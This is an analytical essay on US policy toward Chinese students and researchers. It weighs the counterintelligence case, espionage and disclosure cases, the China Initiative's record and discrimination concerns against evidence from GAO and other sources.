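In late May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. According to NTD's *Lawmaker Says CCP to Blame for US Decision to Revoke Student Visas* (2025), Moolenaar blamed Beijing for the decision, saying the Chinese government was making students abroad do the party's bidding.

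In August 2025, however, President Trump said that the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as were enrolled. This infuriated some of his supporters, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who objected that such students might be loyal to the CCP.

Chinese students can still come, and there has been no mass expulsion, but fewer are getting visas, so neither announcement describes the outcome very well. LaChance (2026), in *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump*, quotes a count in which student visas for Chinese nationals fell 34% from their 2024 level, to 40,034. Some of that drop may be because fewer people applied.

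A rule the administration issued in July 2026 would also have admitted foreign students of any nationality for at most four years at a time, instead of for as long as their studies lasted. *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the administration said this would reduce visa fraud and protect national security. The rule's only separate limit for Chinese nationals was for journalists, who would have been admitted for 90 days, compared with 240 for other foreign journalists.

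A federal judge in Massachusetts postponed the rule limiting foreign students' and journalists' stays the day before it was due to start (People's Daily Online, *U.S. judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists*, 2026). On 16 November he struck it down, finding that the government was trying to discourage something Congress had meant to encourage, and that the limit would have shut out people who needed longer, such as doctoral students. The Chinese news site 中国侨网 reported the ruling and said the government had appealed against the earlier postponement.

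The Pentagon put more direct pressure on universities in August 2026, when it ordered 30 of them to review their ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had two weeks to end any problematic arrangements or risk losing funding. The list has about 130 institutions, mostly Chinese, with some in Russia and Iran, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon didn't explain why it had picked those 30 universities.

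All 30 universities complied. The Pentagon counted more than 80 "termination-related actions" in October, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Moolenaar's office called these the termination of more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern" (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), but the Pentagon said some of the actions were precautions involving bodies that weren't on the list. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) thought the steady loss of research ties was bad for both countries. The order concerned institutions and didn't require any university to turn away a student for being Chinese.

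### The discrimination objection

Critics object mainly to judging people by where they were born. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, said Moore's bill would "paint all Chinese students as a threat", and Representative Judy Chu of California argued that many of them come because they are drawn to democratic values (both in Northwest Asian Weekly, 2025). Some Chinese students called the bill a new Chinese Exclusion Act, according to *Chinese students slam GOP bill that would ban them from U.S. schools*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of an NBC report.

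The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 barred Chinese labourers from entering the United States and kept Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens, but it let students in. The comparison with Moore's bill is therefore inexact. His bill is milder in that it doesn't affect citizenship, but stricter in that it would bar students.

The critics also fear for Americans of Chinese descent. Yang told the Select Committee on 25 June 2026 that the CCP is a serious challenge, but that the United States had repeatedly responded to real foreign threats by harming its own people, as when it imprisoned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He cited surveys in which half of Asian Americans said their ethnic background made them feel unsafe, and he warned that the country was losing scientists it needs (House Select Committee on the CCP, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United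 States*, 2026).

Some conservatives agree with part of this. A writer in The Federalist (2025) argued that there is no evidence that most Chinese students are spies, that Trump's 2020 order was much narrower than Moore's bill, and that a total ban could push students towards the CCP.

The hawks reply that their target is the party, which Moolenaar called "the largest oppressor of Chinese people in the world". But a bill that treats a party official's son and a dissident's daughter alike isn't aimed at the party in any useful sense. Gill adds that studying in America is "a privilege, not a right". That is a fair answer to anyone who claims that foreigners are entitled to a visa, but it doesn't explain why the government should grant the privilege by nationality.

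At the June hearing Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked members not to conflate the threat from the Chinese government with "the harassment of Chinese immigrants, of Chinese-Americans, of Chinese students". Moolenaar replied, "I totally concur with making that distinction." He then spoke only of protecting Chinese Americans and their constitutional rights and didn't mention students, so the two may have agreed on less than it seemed.

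Khanna then confronted another witness, Michael Lucci, whose organisation State Armor advises state governments on foreign threats. He read out a social media post in which Lucci had written about 1.5 million "Chinese Americans" who were "essentially born in Saipan", a US territory in the Pacific, and raised in China. The post ended, "Denaturalize them all."

Lucci did not repeat that demand at the hearing. He said he meant people who were born in a US territory, left within weeks and grew up in China. Taking away their citizenship was "worth considering", he said, and he would consider the same for people from other adversary countries. Khanna called him a racist. Lucci rejected the charge, pointing out that his own wife and children are ethnically Chinese.

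His estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 such births a year is hard to believe, because the whole population of Saipan is a little over 40,000.

If Khanna's distinction is the standard, Moore's and Gill's bills fail it, and so does the committee's recommendation to keep Chinese nationals out of government-supported laboratories. Restricting the ban to certain fields, as Cotton wanted, would affect fewer people but still judge them by nationality. Proclamation 10043 does better because it is based on where someone has worked or studied, although it becomes less precise as officials add large civilian universities to it. The SIRA Act could meet the standard if "associated" means a current job or funding, but would do worse if it means an old degree.

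Yang preferred rules based on "specific, articulable evidence of conduct, not ancestry". He praised the 2021 memorandum on disclosure, which standardised the forms researchers use to report foreign ties when they apply for federal grants. Before that, he said, scientists had faced a patchwork of rules, and Asian Americans had become targets for breaking ones they didn't understand.

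## How strong is the counterintelligence case for these limits?

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying and covert attempts to acquire technology. The counterintelligence case for limiting Chinese researchers rests on the claims that the Chinese state can get useful knowledge out of some of them and that American law is bad at preventing this. It doesn't require most of them to be spies, or even dishonest.

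The argument usually starts with the duty to help state intelligence, which Senator Moody cited in support of her visa bill. The duty comes from Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, but American officials rely on it less than one might expect. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's guidance for universities, doesn't mention it. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), Moolenaar cited a 2017 Chinese security law only to argue that no company in China is truly private. Article 7 establishes what Beijing may demand of its citizens, but it isn't evidence of how often Beijing makes such demands or how many people comply.

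The Chinese state also offers rewards. NCSC describes a recruitment centre in China that offered an expert at an American government laboratory subsidised housing, free schooling for the family and $550,000 a year for research. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told senators in 2018 that China used "nontraditional collectors", people who gather information but are not intelligence officers, such as professors, scientists and students.

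Another concern is pressure from the party. Moolenaar told the June 2026 hearing that it exploits people's family ties in China, business interests and immigration worries, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Even a student who detests the party may have parents in China whom it can threaten. The NCSC guidance gives the example of a Chinese music student in Boston who threatened to report a fellow student to China's security services, so that they could target her family, after she put up fliers supporting democracy. A ban on Chinese students would have kept out the student who was threatened as well as the one who threatened her.

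The last step in the argument is that much of the transfer is legal. Stoff (2025) makes this point best in *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff*. He spent 18 years in the federal government, much of it studying how China acquires technology, and says China's methods in fundamental research often involve neither espionage nor intellectual property theft as American criminal law defines them. He calls the government's message that China is stealing secrets from academia "misleading and misguided". David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the June hearing that trade-theft cases are hard to prosecute even with overwhelming evidence.

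If Stoff and Shedd are right, we should expect few convictions whether the problem is large or small, so the shortage of cases is not evidence for or against the hawks' view.

### Spying and smuggling cases

Ji Chaoqun is the clearest example of a Chinese student who worked for Chinese intelligence. According to NCSC guidance, China's Ministry of State Security recruited him before he came to America and told him to collect information on aerospace engineers it might recruit. He later joined the US Army and planned to apply to the CIA or FBI. He went to prison. The guidance also describes a Russian operative who studied at Johns Hopkins University while posing as a Brazilian, which shows one weakness of screening by nationality.

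Moolenaar has put more emphasis on the five students at Camp Grayling, a military training site in northern Michigan. In August 2023, a National Guard sergeant major found them near a lake after midnight, during a large exercise. One said, "We are media," and they agreed to leave. *5 Chinese nationals charged with covering up midnight visit* (White, 2024) reported that they had booked a motel room a week earlier, and that one man's hard drive contained two pictures of military vehicles from that night. The men said they had come to see a meteor shower. Investigators say the men later discussed clearing photos from their cameras and phones.

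Prosecutors charged the five with conspiracy, making false statements and destroying records, but not with espionage or anything they did at the camp. Rep. John Moolenaar's office nevertheless titled its 2024 press release *FBI Charges Chinese Nationals with Spying at Camp Grayling*. Taiwanese personnel were at the exercise, which would interest Beijing, but Inside Higher Ed noted that, according to the complaint, Taiwan's participation was already public. The five were not in custody when prosecutors filed the charges, and no court had tested the charges.

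If the men lied and deleted photos, that is suspicious. But nobody accused them of taking anything from a laboratory. Nor did anyone accuse two other Michigan students of doing so, who received prison sentences in 2020 for illegally photographing a naval air station in Florida.

Other Michigan cases do involve laboratories. The Justice Department's *Chinese Nationals Charged with Conspiracy and Smuggling a Dangerous Biological Pathogen* announced charges against Yunqing Jian and Zunyong Liu. Jian pleaded guilty in November 2025. The department's *Three Chinese National Scholars from University of Michigan Laboratory Charged* announced similar smuggling charges against three more researchers. In both cases the material was going into the United States, which may well be a biosecurity problem but isn't a leak of American technology to China.

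A count of convictions would not include the best example of what the hawks fear. In July 2026, Moolenaar said that Pentagon-funded stealth research at Duke University had ended up in China and had "reportedly contributed" to the J-20 fighter. He appears to mean the work of Liu Ruopeng, a Chinese doctoral student in a Duke laboratory that designed materials to bend radar waves around objects. Liu brought colleagues from China into the work and later founded a company there in the same field. The FBI investigated, but prosecutors never charged him, and he denies wrongdoing.

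### Undisclosed jobs and stolen secrets

Most of the documented misconduct in universities involves professors who take Chinese posts or money and hide them from their employers or funders. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, asked for leave from teaching to look after a newborn child. According to NCSC, he then spent almost the whole semester working in China under a Thousand Talents contract, and defrauded his university of $20,189. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, lied to federal authorities about a contract worth up to $50,000 a month. He now works full-time in Shenzhen. Both men committed crimes, but neither was convicted of stealing research, and a ban on Chinese nationals would not have applied to either of them.

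In October 2026, Moolenaar published more than 700 pages of similar cases from the files of the National Science Foundation's inspector general, along with the House Select Committee on the CCP's report *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The committee says the files document undisclosed appointments, pay from Chinese institutions, membership of talent programmes and "conflicts of commitment", which means promising the same working time to two employers. Some of the concealment continued for several years and across several grants.

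Hiding foreign pay isn't the same as theft. To prove theft under the Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors must show that someone took, or tried to take, a trade secret, meaning valuable information that its owner made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Scientists intend to publish fundamental research, so there is often no secret to steal. A professor who hides a salary from Wuhan has deceived the American funder even if nothing leaks, and a professor may still pass on valuable know-how after disclosing everything. By putting "theft" in the title, the committee makes the files sound like evidence of theft, which they may not be.

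The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has better numbers for medical research. In October 2026, GAO's *Research Security* reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had received 697 allegations of foreign interference from 2017 through 2025. It found disclosure violations in 264, or 38%. NIH generally doesn't check disclosures against additional outside sources unless somebody makes an allegation, so the committee can reasonably suspect that there are more violations.

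### The $600 billion figure

Shedd told the June hearing that the transfer of wealth and knowledge to China comes to about $600 billion a year, a figure he attributed to Wray. The number goes back to the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group whose 2017 update estimated the annual cost at $225 billion to $600 billion.

The $600 billion figure is the top of a wide range. It includes counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets, and it covers thieves in every country, although the commission called China the worst offender. Most of the total rests on an estimate that trade-secret theft costs 1% to 3% of American GDP. The commission took those percentages from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the non-profit CREATe.org. The study reached them by comparing trade-secret theft with other illicit activity, such as corruption and drug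 trafficking, rather than by adding up the value of stolen secrets. The estimate doesn't measure how much leaves through universities.

### What happened under the China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried a campaign based on much of this argument, the China Initiative, which it started in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended in February 2022. Guo, Aloe and Hao's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) compiled a database of 77 of its cases from press releases and court records. Nearly 90% of the roughly 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

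About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial by then. Many of the others were awaiting trial or were out of reach in China, so the remaining 75% can't all be counted as failed prosecutions. The initiative also caught Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer who tried to steal jet engine technology and was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

The Justice Department's China Initiative had a poor record in prosecuting academics. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT, and an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction against Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas.

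*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021) is a study of possible bias over a longer period, written by the law scholar Andrew Kim for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation. Kim examined court records for 276 people charged between 1996 and 2020, and inferred their ethnicity from their names. Convicted defendants with Asian names received sentences about twice as long as those with Western names. Kim also estimated that up to one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been innocent of it, because their cases ended without a conviction for spying or another serious crime.

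Both results call for some caution. Sentencing guidelines add time when a trade secret goes abroad, which could explain part of the gap. A dropped case also doesn't prove innocence. The Justice Department's own review found no evidence that bias had driven its decisions, but Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, agreed that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) measured the effect on scientists by surveying about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States. About 72% didn't feel safe as researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, but records of where scientists publish from also suggest that more were leaving. A 2024 Stanford policy brief reported that departures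 of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and generous Chinese job offers probably account for some of these departures.

### How rare are known cases?

The cases above include eight people charged over things they did as Chinese students in America: Ji, the five at Camp Grayling and the two in Florida. There have been others. The 150 China Initiative defendants included professors, businesspeople and hackers, but even if all of them had been Chinese students, they would equal 0.04% of the 372,532 Chinese students in the peak year, 2019/20, or about one in 2,500. Even this exaggerates the rate of prosecution, because it compares three years of cases with one year's students.

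A Chinese student picked at random is therefore very unlikely to be a known offender. But the rate doesn't measure how many students pass on knowledge undetected or lawfully, and lawful transfer is central to Stoff's argument. Officials also lack good data on which students could pass on knowledge. An older GAO audit, described in HSToday's *GAO*, found that the government had incomplete information on the jobs students held in America, and those jobs might indicate their access to technology.

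Suppose there are 1,500 offenders, ten times our ceiling, and officials have a screening test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. Such a test would surely be better than any real visa interview. It would catch 1,350 offenders, but it would also flag about 18,550 innocent students, nearly 14 for each offender caught.

A hawk can reply that one Liu Ruopeng might do more damage than a thousand ordinary students do good. That may be true in a laboratory working on stealth materials, but it is much harder to believe of a business school, so the argument supports protecting particular laboratories over screening a whole nationality.

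### Has anyone checked for discrimination?

GAO's *Research Security* (January 2026) examined the five agencies that provide over 94% of federal funding for outside research. The law forbids them to discriminate by race or national origin in research security. All five had some safeguards against discrimination, such as several levels of review, but none had assessed whether they worked. The Energy Department rejected GAO's recommendation to assess its safeguards, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination.

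Only NIH had data that GAO could use to look for unequal treatment. Asian researchers faced most of NIH's allegations, and the difference between races remained after GAO adjusted for citizenship and year. Of the 657 allegations up to November 2024, 570 involved China, and GAO notes that Chinese programmes may specifically target ethnically Chinese researchers. GAO found no significant difference between races in the share of cases that ended in serious violations. If NIH had been pursuing Asian scientists on weaker evidence, one would expect that share to be lower for them.

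This is good evidence for the hawks, at least about NIH, but it doesn't help a researcher who was wrongly accused. NIH officials told GAO that researchers can appeal without going through their university, but that none ever had. Universities usually respond for them, and some people GAO interviewed said that universities may care more about keeping their funding than about defending an employee.

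### What America would lose

Most Chinese scientists who earned doctorates in America have stayed. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) estimated that about 90% of Chinese nationals who earned science and engineering doctorates there between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in 2017. Moolenaar cited a much lower figure from a Harvard study, but it measured people's plans, not whether they moved. The data on doctorates predate the China Initiative, but in 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one.

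At the June hearing, Khanna said that 38% of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin. The figure matches the *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* from the think tank MacroPolo, which covers researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so "origin" here means where someone took their first degree. Khanna also mentioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was born in Taiwan but studied in Oregon, so the tracker would have counted him as American.

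Stoff thinks arguments from stay rates are too simple, because China also recruits experts to "serve in place", working for its benefit while living abroad. A scientist who stays can therefore still be a risk, but this doesn't show that many of the 90% who stay are serving China. Watching for undisclosed contracts would be a better remedy than a visa ban, which would lose all the scientists who stay in order to stop the few who serve China.

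### The committee's reply to its critics

In its October report, the House Select Committee on the CCP argues against four objections to tighter rules: that they would harm academic freedom, hold back innovation and create too much paperwork, and that they are unnecessary because universities can police themselves. The committee says its evidence comes from its own investigations, federal enforcement and inspectors' findings.

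That evidence answers the claim about self-policing well. Lewis's university approved his false request for leave, and Georgia Tech took years to report a large foreign contract. The committee also argued that some violations were more than paperwork errors, according to webindia123's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* (2026). This is a fair reply to critics who describe the cases as mostly mistakes on forms, because someone who hides a second job for years does so knowingly, even if he isn't a spy.

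University officials told GAO that common disclosure forms had made the rules easier to follow, which gives the committee some support on administrative burden. But filling in a standard form is much less work than screening every coauthor, which the SIRA Act might require.

Inspectors' files cover only people suspected of breaking rules, so they can't settle the objections about academic freedom and innovation. They leave out scientists who were too frightened to apply for a grant and students who went to Canada instead of the United States. To answer those objections, the committee would have to estimate the harm the restrictions do and show that they prevent something worse.

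Critics press the charge of discrimination harder than any other, but it isn't one of the four objections. GAO's *Equal Opportunity* lists all seven recommendations from the January audit as still open.
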